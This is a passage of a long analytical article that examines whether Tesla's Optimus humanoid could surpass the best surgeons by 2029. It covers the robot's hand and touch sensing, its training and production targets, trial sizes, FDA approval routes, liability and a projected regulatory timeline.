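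The experiments also did not test the humanoids' hands, the part that Musk's argument relies on most. He expects rapid progress partly because robots are becoming more dexterous, but in all three studies the researchers attached the instruments or the endoscope to the robot's arm with a mount or adapter, so no humanoid had to operate with its fingers. A robot that replaced a surgeon in an ordinary operating room would have to pick up a needle holder, feel how firmly it was gripping and change instruments without help.

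## Optimus: hands, training and production

Tesla wants Optimus to use its own fingers for the work that humanoids in the surgical experiments did with mounts. By early December 2026, the company had not publicly shown an Optimus performing any part of an operation on a patient, an animal or a practice model, either by itself or under a surgeon's control. Any estimate of its chances of becoming a surgeon by January 2029 therefore has to be based on its other work, its hands, the plan for training it and how fast Tesla builds it.

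### Autonomous work and remote control

At the launch of Tesla's robotaxi in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks, posed for photos and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were remotely controlling at least some of the robots, which Tesla did not advertise. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought it was copying an operator taking off a headset. Tesla did not respond to questions, so the cause is unknown.

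Musk has said that other demonstrations were autonomous. In October 2025, Tesla posted a video of an Optimus practising martial arts, and he wrote that it was "AI, not tele-operated". If so, the software kept the robot balanced through fast movements, which is difficult. But engineers can prepare a martial arts routine in advance, and the robot did not have to handle anything fragile.

Musk used to say that Optimus was already doing tasks autonomously in Tesla's factories, but in January 2026 he admitted that none of the robots was doing useful work, according to Electrek. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, he said that the impressive videos of humanoids online were "pre-programmed or remote controlled" and that no humanoid could yet do general tasks, though he expects Optimus to be the first that can. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but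 the robots can't generalize* that the software still could not apply what it had learned to new situations.

On 19 November 2026, Musk said that Optimus would be able to take out the rubbish, wash the dishes and put them in a cupboard within 12 to 18 months, according to IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026). That would be between November 2027 and May 2028, leaving 8 to 14 months to get from washing dishes to outperforming the best surgeons. A robot might master one standard operation before it could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, since machines do not have to learn skills in the order that people find them difficult. But Musk's surgery forecast also covers emergencies, in which few things are in their expected places.

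He has also promised a more convincing demonstration. In October he said that within one or two months Tesla would show Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026). In November he again said one or two months. On the first weekend of December Tesla showed an Optimus in London, where it waved to visitors, who could take selfies with it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026).

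### The hand

Musk says Optimus will have "human and then superhuman dexterity". Dexterity depends partly on a hand's degrees of freedom, the independent ways its joints can move. In November 2024 Tesla showed a hand with 22 of them, twice as many as the previous version. Motors in the forearm pull the fingers by cables, much as a person's forearm muscles pull on tendons. This keeps the fingers slim and light, but cables stretch and rub, and each added degree of freedom adds parts that can fail.

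In a CNN interview republished in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, RJ Scaringe said that each degree of freedom is "a motor, an actuator, a gearbox and a motor drive". Scaringe runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that builds factory robots without legs, so he is a competitor, but Tesla's managers also describe the hand as the hardest part of the hardware. On the October call, they said that most of the robot's electromechanical design was nearly settled but the hand still had problems with its custom gears, structure and long-term reliability, according to 易. Lambert's September article cites a report that the hands break.

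Touch sensors make it harder to build a durable hand. Musk told investors that a hand has to survive a lot of wear without damage to its sensors and still be "squishy enough to pick up delicate objects". A soft fingertip moulds itself to an object, and a sensor close to the surface can detect a light touch, but the surface wears out first. A harder cover would protect the sensor but make it less sensitive. People avoid this problem because skin grows back, a comparison Musk made at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, according to Cailian Press's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026).

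Surgery might be gentler on the hands than factory work. Most of the forces are small, an operation lasts hours rather than a whole shift of lifting, and a hospital could replace a worn hand between patients, just as hospitals already discard da Vinci instruments after a set number of uses. But a failure would matter far more than dropping a box in a factory, because a surgeon would have to take over at once if a finger jammed while holding a bleeding artery. Musk worries about breakdowns even in ordinary use, and pointed out on the July call that people would have to carry a 70-kilogram robot away "like a body".

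Tesla does not appear to have published how accurately an Optimus can place its fingertips. Musk did mention micrometre precision on 3 December, but he was talking about how Tesla machines gears. A robot with perfectly made gears can still miss, because a small error in a joint grows with distance:

error at the fingertip ≈ distance from the joint × error in the joint's angle (in radians)

If Optimus's fingertip is 0.7 metres from its shoulder, an error of a tenth of a degree (0.00175 radians) at the shoulder will move the fingertip by about 1.2 millimetres. The elbow, wrist and finger joints add errors of their own. The shoulder error alone would make Optimus slightly less accurate than the surgical robots in hospitals, and surgeons who join blood vessels only a millimetre wide have to place each stitch more accurately still. To keep the shoulder's share of the error down to 0.1 millimetres,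 Optimus would have to hold that joint to within about 0.008 degrees.

Surgeons' arms are not that accurate either. Surgeons rest their wrists on something, feel when the needle meets resistance and correct themselves, as the surgeon steering the humanoid in San Diego did. Optimus therefore may not need superhuman mechanics, but it would need very good sensors and software that could make good use of their data.

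### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, thinks that Tesla is training its robots in a way that cannot give them those senses. In an essay of September 2025 he called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*. His reasoning has three steps:

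1. People are dexterous largely because of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light contact, most densely packed near the fingertips, and 15 families of neurons respond to different kinds of pressure and vibration.
2. AI became good at speech and images because engineers had huge collections of recorded speech and images to train it on. There is no comparable collection of touch data.
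3. Tesla and its competitor Figure train humanoids on videos of people doing tasks, and a video does not record what the hand feels.

Brooks concludes that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much companies spend on this kind of training. He expects the successful robots of 15 years from now to have wheels and several arms, though people may still call them humanoids.

The third step is plainly true of surgery. A video of a surgeon tying a knot shows where the thread goes but not how hard the surgeon pulls, and a little too much force will tear the tissue or snap the thread. A robot could learn something about force from how the tissue stretches and turns pale. Surgeons using the da Vinci judge force this way, because most models give them no sense of touch. Millions of successful operations show that a person can operate by sight alone, so Brooks's argument does not rule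 out a robot surgeon.

However, those surgeons had learned how flesh behaves from years of open surgery and everyday life. Optimus would need touch to keep hold of its instruments. It would need touch even more for open surgery, in which surgeons feel for a pulse, a hidden tumour or the edge of an organ they cannot see.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained on the July call why he expects the training to work. He was answering a shareholder's question about data, not responding to Brooks, but the issue is the same. Because Optimus has a human shape, he said, it can learn from anyone, by watching Tesla's factory workers and the countless internet videos of people at work and at home. A dedicated team then supplies a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations. Finally, the robots practise the tasks themselves and learn from both their failures and their successes, a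 method called reinforcement learning.

The practice stage addresses Brooks's objection, because a robot's sensors record the forces each time it grasps something, so practice would produce the touch data that videos lack. But the need for practice also supports much of his argument, since it means that video is only a starting point. Elluswamy expects practice to close any "minor" gaps between the robot's body and a person's, while Brooks would say that touch is most of what there is to learn. How well practice works will depend on whether Tesla's fingertip sensors can register enough detail and withstand repeated use.

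Elluswamy's best evidence is Tesla's self-driving software, which also turns camera images directly into movements. By July its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision, and by December Tesla put the total above 10 million, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). This is a considerable success for learning from cameras, but driving well means avoiding contact with objects, so it is weak evidence that the same approach can control a hand.

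### The Optimus Academy

Tesla's cars had another advantage over Optimus, because millions of customers were already driving them and recording data, whereas hardly anyone outside Tesla has an Optimus. On 21 October 2026 Musk said that Tesla would therefore have to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just so that they could practise, as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*.

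Tesla calls this programme the Optimus Academy. Software trained on recordings of people gives the robots a first, clumsy version of a skill. The robots then repeat the task in simulation and in the real world, and engineers use the results to improve the software for all of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Stanciuc also cites a Business Insider report that trainers at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, wore helmets with cameras to record tasks for the robots to learn. Tesla had already told investors in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the first robots off the production line would go to the Academy.

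If 10,000 Optimus robots practised for 16 hours a day, they would gain 160,000 hours of experience daily, while SRT-H learned its phase of gallbladder surgery from about 20 hours of recordings. Practice on that scale might well solve basic problems of grip and coordination that any robot surgeon with hands would face. It would also let engineers see how small errors build up.

Little of this experience would concern surgery, though. Elluswamy spoke of industrial and household tasks, and neither he nor Musk has announced that robots in the Academy will practise on tissue. A robot can drop a thousand plates while it learns to stack them, and a camera can confirm whether each plate is on the shelf. Tesla could buy artificial organs and animal tissue for robots to practise on, but the Seoul experiments suggest that software for operating on living tissue has to be trained on living tissue.

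The timing is also tight. If Tesla builds 500 robots a week, roughly the current rate, it will need 20 weeks to make 10,000 and 40 weeks to make 20,000. The Academy would then reach its planned size some time in 2027, before the robots had learned general tasks or been adapted to surgery. In October, nine months after he made the forecast, Musk in effect admitted that Tesla still lacked the data to teach Optimus ordinary work.

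Tesla expects to mass-produce its AI5 chip from around the second quarter of 2027, and Musk has said that it will go into Optimus first. 凤凰网科技 reports that the chip has about ten times the computing power of the present one. Of the three things Musk expects to improve exponentially, Tesla can therefore show the most definite progress on chips. A faster chip would help the robot interpret what it sees and react sooner, but it would not make the fingers last longer.

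### Production targets since 2022

Tesla has repeatedly missed its dates for Optimus, though it has met one important target. Electrek notes that Musk promised 10,000 robots for 2025. In March 2025 he lowered the target to about 5,000 and told employees to expect around 50,000 in 2026. In October 2025 Tesla said it would reveal a production-ready prototype in the first quarter of 2026, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tesla still had not formally unveiled this third version, which was about eight months late, by the shareholder meeting in December, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

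| Date of statement | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production to start in 2023, if all went well | It started in the third quarter of 2026 |
| April 2024 | Sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | None; Tesla now says around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed; in January 2026 no Optimus was doing useful work |
| March 2025 | About 50,000 robots in 2026 | Out of reach at several hundred a week |
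| October 2025 | Prototype of the third version in early 2026 | No formal unveiling |
| October 2025 | A production line by late 2026, eventually for a million robots a year | Running, at a small fraction of that rate |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

In the 32 months between April 2024 and December 2026, the date for the first deliveries to outside customers slipped by 24 months. If it slips by another two years, deliveries will begin around the end of 2029, after Musk's first deadline for robot surgeons and weeks before the later one. But the current date matches the one he gave in Davos in January 2026, so it may be more reliable than the earlier ones.

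Tesla did meet its target for the Fremont line. It replaced its Model S and Model X lines with new ones and began making what it calls the first production-quality humanoids. According to IT之家, reports put output at several hundred a week, about ten times the second-quarter rate. Tesla has not published a figure. Its third-quarter update describes the line as being in an "Early Ramp" and gives no output target, as noted in EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

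Optimus is hard to produce because nearly every part of it is new. A carmaker can buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Musk said in July that for Optimus "there is no supply chain". He called it the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to mass-produce, and warned that output would stay low for a long time before rising steeply. In October he said that about 10,000 things had to go right, and that the slowest of them would set the pace. Electrek adds that Tesla's Cybertruck took more than a year to get from first production to meaningful numbers, even though the company already knew how to build cars. Money is unlikely to be the constraint, since Tesla had $43.5 billion in cash and investments at the end of June.

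On 3 December Musk told shareholders that he expected "a very useful robot and one that is made at scale" in roughly the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla would start delivering robots to outside customers around the end of that year, first for dangerous and repetitive industrial work and later for homes. Tesla is designing the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, but Cailian Press notes that Musk did not give this as the figure for 2027. A second factory is under construction in Austin, where Musk has said he aspires to make 10 million robots a year.

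### Counting robots against surgeons

Musk also predicted that robot surgeons would outnumber human ones. *Global distribution of surgeons, anaesthesiologists, and obstetricians* (Holmer et al., 2015) estimated that the world had about 1,113,000 specialist surgeons and 483,000 obstetricians, many of whom also operate. Both numbers have probably grown since, so Musk's target is probably slightly higher than they suggest.

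Mass production would begin between 1 October 2027 and 1 January 2028, leaving about 12 to 15 months before the deadline in early January 2029. If every Optimus counted as a surgeon, including those that carry boxes, Tesla would have to build about 74,000 robots a month from October, or 93,000 from January, to outnumber the specialist surgeons alone. The table gives these rates per week because Tesla's own target is weekly.

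| Start of production at full speed | Robots a week to outnumber surgeons | Robots a week to outnumber surgeons and obstetricians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 (66 weeks) | 16,900 | 24,200 |
| 1 January 2028 (53 weeks) | 21,000 | 30,100 |

In October 2026 Musk said that Tesla would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. If Tesla reached that rate on 1 October 2027 and sustained it, it would have built 1.32 million robots by the deadline, enough to outnumber the surgeons but not the surgeons and obstetricians combined. If it reached that rate three months later, it would have built 1.06 million, slightly too few to outnumber the surgeons alone.

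Both cases assume that the line starts at full speed, but Musk has warned of a long, slow start. If output climbed steadily from 500 a week in October 2027 to 20,000 a week at the deadline, Tesla would build about 680,000 robots, roughly 60% of the number of surgeons. Robots built before October 2027 would probably add a few tens of thousands. To outnumber surgeons with a steady climb, Tesla would have to reach around 33,000 a week by the deadline, well above the Fremont line's design capacity.

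Gears may limit production even more. Many of a humanoid's joints need a harmonic reducer, a compact gear that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one with almost no play. A million Optimus robots would need 14 million reducers, about six times current annual world output, according to QbitAI's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026). Even if Tesla bought every reducer now made, it would have enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. When a shareholder raised the gear shortage on 3 December, Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make gears, some more than ten times as efficient as existing methods. If these work at scale, they would greatly ease the shortage.

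A shortage of AI chips could also limit production. Musk said in July that without Terafab, the chip factory Tesla is planning in Texas, the company would not have enough of them to scale up Optimus. Tesla aims to start volume production there in late 2028, just before the deadline. Samsung and TSMC will make chips for the robot in the meantime, so the shortage may affect the tens of millions of robots Musk wants later more than the first million.

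One extra year would make a great difference. If Tesla climbed steadily to 20,000 robots a week in January 2029 and then held that rate, it would have built about 1.7 million by January 2030, more than all the surgeons and obstetricians in Holmer and colleagues' estimate. The loose version of Musk's claim about numbers is therefore ambitious but possible within the margin he allowed himself.

The version of the claim that matters to patients is much harder to fulfil, because Tesla intends its first robots for the Academy and for industry. If one Optimus in ten went to a hospital to operate, Tesla would have to build more than 11 million to outnumber the specialist surgeons. Hospitals would also have to acquire over a million robot surgeons within about a year, even with no time set aside for trials. That is nearly a hundred times the number of da Vinci systems they have acquired in 26 years.

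## What it would take to show that a robot beats the best surgeons

To show that Optimus is better than the best surgeons, researchers would have to compare its patients' outcomes with those of the surgeons' patients. The number of robots a hospital owns would not show how well they operate.

### How researchers compare surgeons

Researchers usually count deaths, complications, repeat operations and readmissions in the first 30 or 90 days. Deaths are hard to miscount but rare after most operations. Complications are more common, but some hospitals record them more carefully than others. A repeat operation can be a good sign if the surgeon operated again early and saved a patient who would have died after a longer delay.

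Surgeons also treat different patients. In laparoscopic gallbladder removals, surgeons injured the bile duct in 0.15% of low-risk patients and 0.33% of high-risk patients, according to *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. A surgeon who accepted only easy cases could look twice as safe as an equally good colleague. Researchers adjust for age, other illnesses and the diagnosis, but they cannot adjust for anything missing from the records.

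Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study of about a million gallbladder removals on patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. After the usual adjustments, 0.7% of patients who had robotic surgery had a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair, compared with 0.2% after laparoscopic surgery. The researchers then tried to account for unrecorded differences between patients by using how often surgeons in each region had chosen the robot the year before. This regional rate affects a patient's chance of having robotic surgery but should not otherwise affect the injury rate. The estimated injury rate for robotic surgery fell to 0.4%, so part of the apparent harm may have come from differences between the patients.

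Inexperience probably explains some of the rest. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* reports that 87% of the surgeons who used a robot had done fewer than ten of these operations with it, and estimates that they would need 300 to 450 to match the laparoscopic injury rate. Experienced robotic surgeons report injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%, according to *Robotic Cholecystectomy*. How safe a robot appears can therefore depend on which surgeons' patients a study includes.

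A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties. It assigns patients to the robot or a surgeon at random, so the two groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

### Why the best surgeons are hard to identify

Someone would still have to choose the surgeons for the trial, which could be done by having other surgeons rate videos of their operations, as Birkmeyer and colleagues did in Michigan. Patients of the top-rated quarter had fewer complications and were less likely to die than patients of the bottom quarter (0.05% compared with 0.26%), according to *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*. The top quarter also took 98 minutes per operation, compared with 137 for the bottom quarter. A 2020 study of 17 surgeons, cited in *Evolution of the digital operating room*, attributed more than a quarter of the variation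 in complication rates to skill.

But a highly rated technique does not improve every result. The same review of video-based tools lists a later study of 3,631 weight-loss patients, which found no significant difference between surgeons rated in the top and bottom quarters in their patients' weight loss, recovery from illnesses such as diabetes, or satisfaction. Ratings have other limits. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of kidney surgery, used videos that the surgeons had volunteered, and the raters did not know how ill the patients were or how difficult the tumours were.

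Death rates are even less useful for identifying individual surgeons. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) analysed the figures that the National Health Service publishes for each surgeon. Surgeons who removed colon cancers performed a median of 55 of these operations in three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. With so few cases, the figures would identify only about a fifth of surgeons whose true death rate was three times the average.

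Outstanding surgeons are even harder to spot. An average surgeon, with a true death rate of 3%, has a 19% chance of losing none of 55 patients (0.97⁵⁵). A surgeon with half that rate has a 44% chance (0.985⁵⁵). Since average surgeons far outnumber outstanding ones, most of the perfect records probably belong to average surgeons who were lucky.

But some surgeons are better than others. *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection* covers emergency repairs of a tear in the body's main artery. Patients' chances of survival depended on who operated, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' risk and for how many such repairs the surgeon and hospital did. The choice of anaesthetist made no measurable difference. Results were better for surgeons who did more than five of these repairs a year. Few hip or gallbladder surgeons ever do that many, so "the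 best surgeons" are different people for each operation, and Optimus would have to beat each group at its own speciality.

A trial would need a definition of "the best surgeons" that both sides accepted in advance, such as surgeons in the top quarter of peer ratings who do the operation at least 100 times a year. Optimus would be easier to assess because, if every robot ran the same software on the same hardware, researchers could treat them all as one surgeon with a very large caseload.

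### How many patients a trial would need

The size of the trial depends on how common the complication is and how large a difference the researchers want to detect. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, p₁ is the surgeons' complication rate and p₂ is the robot's. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference to 5% if the two are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

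If surgeons have a complication rate of 10% and the robot has a rate of 5%, each group needs n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.05², or about 430 patients. For a rare but serious injury that the robot reduces from 0.3% to 0.15%, the same formula gives about 15,600 patients per group.

Gallbladder removal has complication rates close to both examples. Kalata and colleagues found serious complications after 8.6% of laparoscopic operations. Bile duct injuries that needed repair occurred in 0.3% of these operations in 2010 and 0.1% by 2019. The table also includes the results of Michigan's top-rated weight-loss surgeons, because Musk's claim is about the best surgeons.

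| Outcome | Surgeons' rate | Robot's rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious complication, gallbladder removal | 8.6% | 4.3% | 510 |
| Bile duct injury, 2010 rate | 0.3% | 0.15% | 15,600 |
| Bile duct injury, 2019 rate | 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| Any complication, top-rated weight-loss surgeons | 5.2% | 2.6% | 870 |
| The same, if the robot prevents only a quarter of complications | 5.2% | 3.9% | 4,000 |
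| Death, top-rated weight-loss surgeons | 0.05% | 0.025% | 94,000 |

The better the surgeons, the larger the trial has to be, because their patients have fewer complications to prevent. If a robot were a little safer than the best surgeons, a trial of a thousand patients would probably miss the difference. The calculated trial sizes are also minimums, because some patients drop out, and patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information than the formula assumes.

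A trial that measured only common complications could miss rare, disastrous ones. A trial would have needed about 2,800 patients in each group to detect the difference between 0.2% and 0.7% that Kalata and colleagues reported. Surgeons had adopted the robot for gallbladder removal long before anyone had that much data. SRT-H's makers tested it on eight gallbladders.

### The American route to approval

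The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a set of slides by an FDA official, outlines the main routes to market:

- In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is the usual route for Class II, moderate risk.
- A De Novo request is for a new kind of device that has no such predecessor but is still of moderate risk.
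- Premarket approval is for Class III, high risk. The company has to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

The 510(k) route can be quick. In January 2026, the FDA cleared a da Vinci submission after 63 days, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K253556*. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 had come to market this way, and only 19 of the 49 had clinical data. Clearing a robot on limited evidence is easier to defend when a surgeon controls it and can stop if something looks wrong.

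An Optimus that operated alone would have no close predecessor. Agler's examples of autonomy in devices the FDA has already handled include Maestro, a robot that keeps a surgical camera pointed at the instruments, but a camera holder is a poor basis for approving a machine that cuts. Agler warns that adding autonomy can push a Class II device into premarket approval. Agler also lists new dangers. The machine may complete an error before anyone can stop it or fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, and the people watching may trust it too much or lose track of what it is doing.

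Before a trial in people, Tesla would need laboratory and animal tests, approval from a hospital ethics board and an exemption from the FDA to use an unapproved device. The FDA has 30 days to respond to the exemption request. The first trial would probably involve a handful of patients with a surgeon ready to take over, and a large trial comparing the robot with surgeons would follow. The FDA then aims to review an application for premarket approval within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel, not counting time waiting for the company's answers.

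Tesla does not appear to have announced any application to test or sell Optimus as a medical device. It could still have filed one, because the FDA normally keeps a request to begin human trials confidential until the company discloses it.

Device approval alone might not be enough. Yang and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Medical robotics* that a fully autonomous robot would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while other bodies licensed it as a surgeon. US states license doctors, so Tesla might have to persuade dozens of medical boards or get new laws passed.

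### Rules in flux

In the second half of 2026, the FDA worked on guidance for surgical robots but did not create a special regulatory route for autonomous ones. It issued draft guidance in September (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*) and made surgical robots a guidance priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft covers "robotically assisted" devices, a term that Lee and colleagues say the agency adopted to stress that a surgeon controls them. The FDA held a separate two-day workshop on autonomy, beginning on 2 December, which it announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). The agency is still asking how to weigh the benefits and risks, so it is unlikely to have settled rules within months.

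The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI gives the best idea of what the agency might ask for. Such devices could include a robot whose movements come from a large AI model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, explains that the FDA's paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an error could do. A robot performing surgery alone would be at the top of both scales. The FDA would test such products somewhat as medicine tests doctors, with standard examinations followed by supervised work in increasingly realistic settings.

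One test proposed in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is whether an autonomous AI system stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. That makes sense for software that orders drugs, but almost every surgical cut is irreversible, so a strict version of the rule would put a surgeon back in charge of the operation. The paper states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy, so the FDA may never adopt the idea.

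Software that changes after approval is a further complication. The FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the company will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda* explains. Tesla could probably use such a plan to improve how well Optimus recognises a blood vessel. Diamandis's idea of a shared memory implies that the robots would learn from one another, and getting advance permission for whatever they might learn would be much harder. After a large enough update, the results of an earlier trial might also no longer apply to the robot.

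In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices under the Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed the last of the high-risk duties to August 2028. The organisers of a robotics meeting, *Workshop at ICRA 2024*, understood the Act to require continuous supervision by a person who can stop or change what the machine is doing. If regulators agree, Europe could allow robots to operate by themselves, but only under supervision. One person might be able to supervise several robots, but the need for supervision would still limit how many could work at once.

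### Liability and consent

Lee and colleagues note that a surgeon who controls the robot is responsible for the safety of the procedure. An injured patient can sue the surgeon, and sometimes the hospital, for negligence, and can also sue the manufacturer over a defect or a missing warning. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, not only the surgeon, of its dangers.

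If no surgeon controls the robot, an injured patient loses the most obvious person to sue. The hospital might be liable if it had maintained the robot badly or used it on an unsuitable patient. Tesla might be liable if the robot was defective, but an injury alone would not prove a defect, since even a robot with better results than any surgeon would sometimes harm people. A court would have to decide what the robot should have done, and whether to judge it against a competent surgeon or other robots.

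Premarket approval, the strictest route to approval, could make it harder to sue Tesla. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that it blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. A patient injured by an approved Optimus might then have no surgeon to sue and few claims against Tesla. Legislators could set up a compensation fund for such patients, or Tesla could agree to pay for injuries, which would also show how much it trusted the robot.

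Consent is easier to arrange, at least for planned surgery. A patient would need to know that the robot makes its own decisions, how often it has done the operation, who can take over and whether a human surgeon is available instead. Someone would have to explain this and answer questions, which is normally the surgeon's job. Emergencies are harder because the patient may be unconscious. American rules allow some emergency research without consent, but only under strict conditions that include consulting the community beforehand. In a village with no surgeon, patients who refused the robot would have to go without the operation, so their consent would be weak evidence that they trusted it.

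### A calendar to January 2029

Suppose, generously, that Tesla has an Optimus ready for animal tests in January 2027, that it attempts only gallbladder removal, and that nothing goes wrong. The FDA's time limits and some optimistic guesses for the other steps give this schedule:

| Step | Time | Finished by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests, with advice from the FDA | 6 months | June 2027 |
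| Permission to begin a human trial | 1 month | July 2027 |
| First patients, with a surgeon ready to take over | 6 months | January 2028 |
| Trial with about 1,000 patients, including 30 days of follow-up | 9 months | October 2028 |
| Analysis and application | 2 months | December 2028 |
| FDA review without an outside panel | 6 months | June 2029 |

On this schedule, Tesla could have evidence of fewer serious complications just before Musk's first deadline, but the FDA would not approve the robot until about six months after it. Nine months is very fast for a trial of this size. The slightly larger REAL trial of rectal cancer surgery took more than four years to enrol its patients, although gallbladder patients are much easier to find. The FDA would probably want an outside panel for the first autonomous surgeon, and that could add nearly five months.

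The starting date is the least realistic part, because Musk does not expect a useful robot until the fourth quarter of 2027. If animal tests began in October 2027, the trial would end in July 2029 and approval would come in March 2030, just after even the later deadline.

The trial in the schedule is also too small to compare rates of bile duct injury. At the 2010 rate, that comparison would need about 31,200 patients in total. Recruitment would take a year if 100 hospitals each enrolled six patients a week, and counting injuries for a year after surgery, as Kalata and colleagues did, would add another year. This trial would cover only one operation. Dupont noted in the Harvard Gazette interview that regulators approve medical devices for specific procedures, so Tesla would need more evidence for heart, brain and spine surgery. It could run those trials in parallel, but only once the robot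 could do all those operations.

### How it could happen sooner

Tesla could start with something much simpler than gallbladder surgery. Machines already carry out the central step of several treatments under supervision. *Surgery 4.0* describes one example, radiosurgery, in which a robotic system delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician watches. An Optimus that only closed skin wounds would need a smaller trial, fall into a lower risk class and perhaps qualify for the De Novo route. It might well outperform the best surgeons at that one task by 2029, though that would fall far short of Musk's prediction.

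The FDA also has ways to move faster. Its Breakthrough Devices Program gives priority to devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, and a programme that assigns companies a personal adviser has covered all kinds of devices since July 2026, according to Agler. The August discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would put more of the risk on the first patients, but it would suit Optimus, because a fleet of identical robots could report every operation and reveal rare injuries faster than any trial.

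Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group, proposed a different test in The Fulcrum's *Will Generative AI Robots Replace Surgeons?*. Expert surgeons would watch recordings of operations without knowing whether a person or an AI had performed them, and regulators would approve the AI once it consistently matched experts. Such a study could be much smaller than one that counts complications, because every recording produces a score while most patients have no complications. The Michigan results suggest that the scores would help predict complications. However, those results come from human surgeons, who usually have years of clinical judgement as well as skilled hands, and a robot might have the skill without the judgement. Pearl thought autonomous surgery could take five or ten years, depending on how well hospitals, surgeons and companies worked together.

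Countries with few surgeons have the best reason to adopt robot surgeons early. Surgeons abroad are already making progress with remote operations while the United States hesitates, as Kelly (2026) describes in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*. But early use in countries with few surgeons would not test Musk's claim, because it would compare the robot's patients with people who had no operation rather than with the best surgeons' patients. Many smaller regulators also rely on American or European approvals, which would remove much of the head start.

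Regulatory approval would not show that Optimus is better than a surgeon. The FDA has cleared surgical robots based on 30 days of follow-up, without evaluating whether patients' cancers came back, according to an agency warning quoted in FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*. *Citizen Petition* (February 2026) asked the FDA to withdraw its clearance of one da Vinci model for a type of breast removal until there were long-term data on cancer.

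Conversely, Optimus could become better than the best surgeons in late 2028, while regulators were still reviewing the application. Musk would then be right about its skill even if hospitals could not yet legally use it routinely, so a delay in approval cannot refute that claim. Delays matter far more to his claims about numbers and access, because a robot awaiting approval cannot treat the public, however good it is.

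## What surgeons and physicians replied, including on medical school

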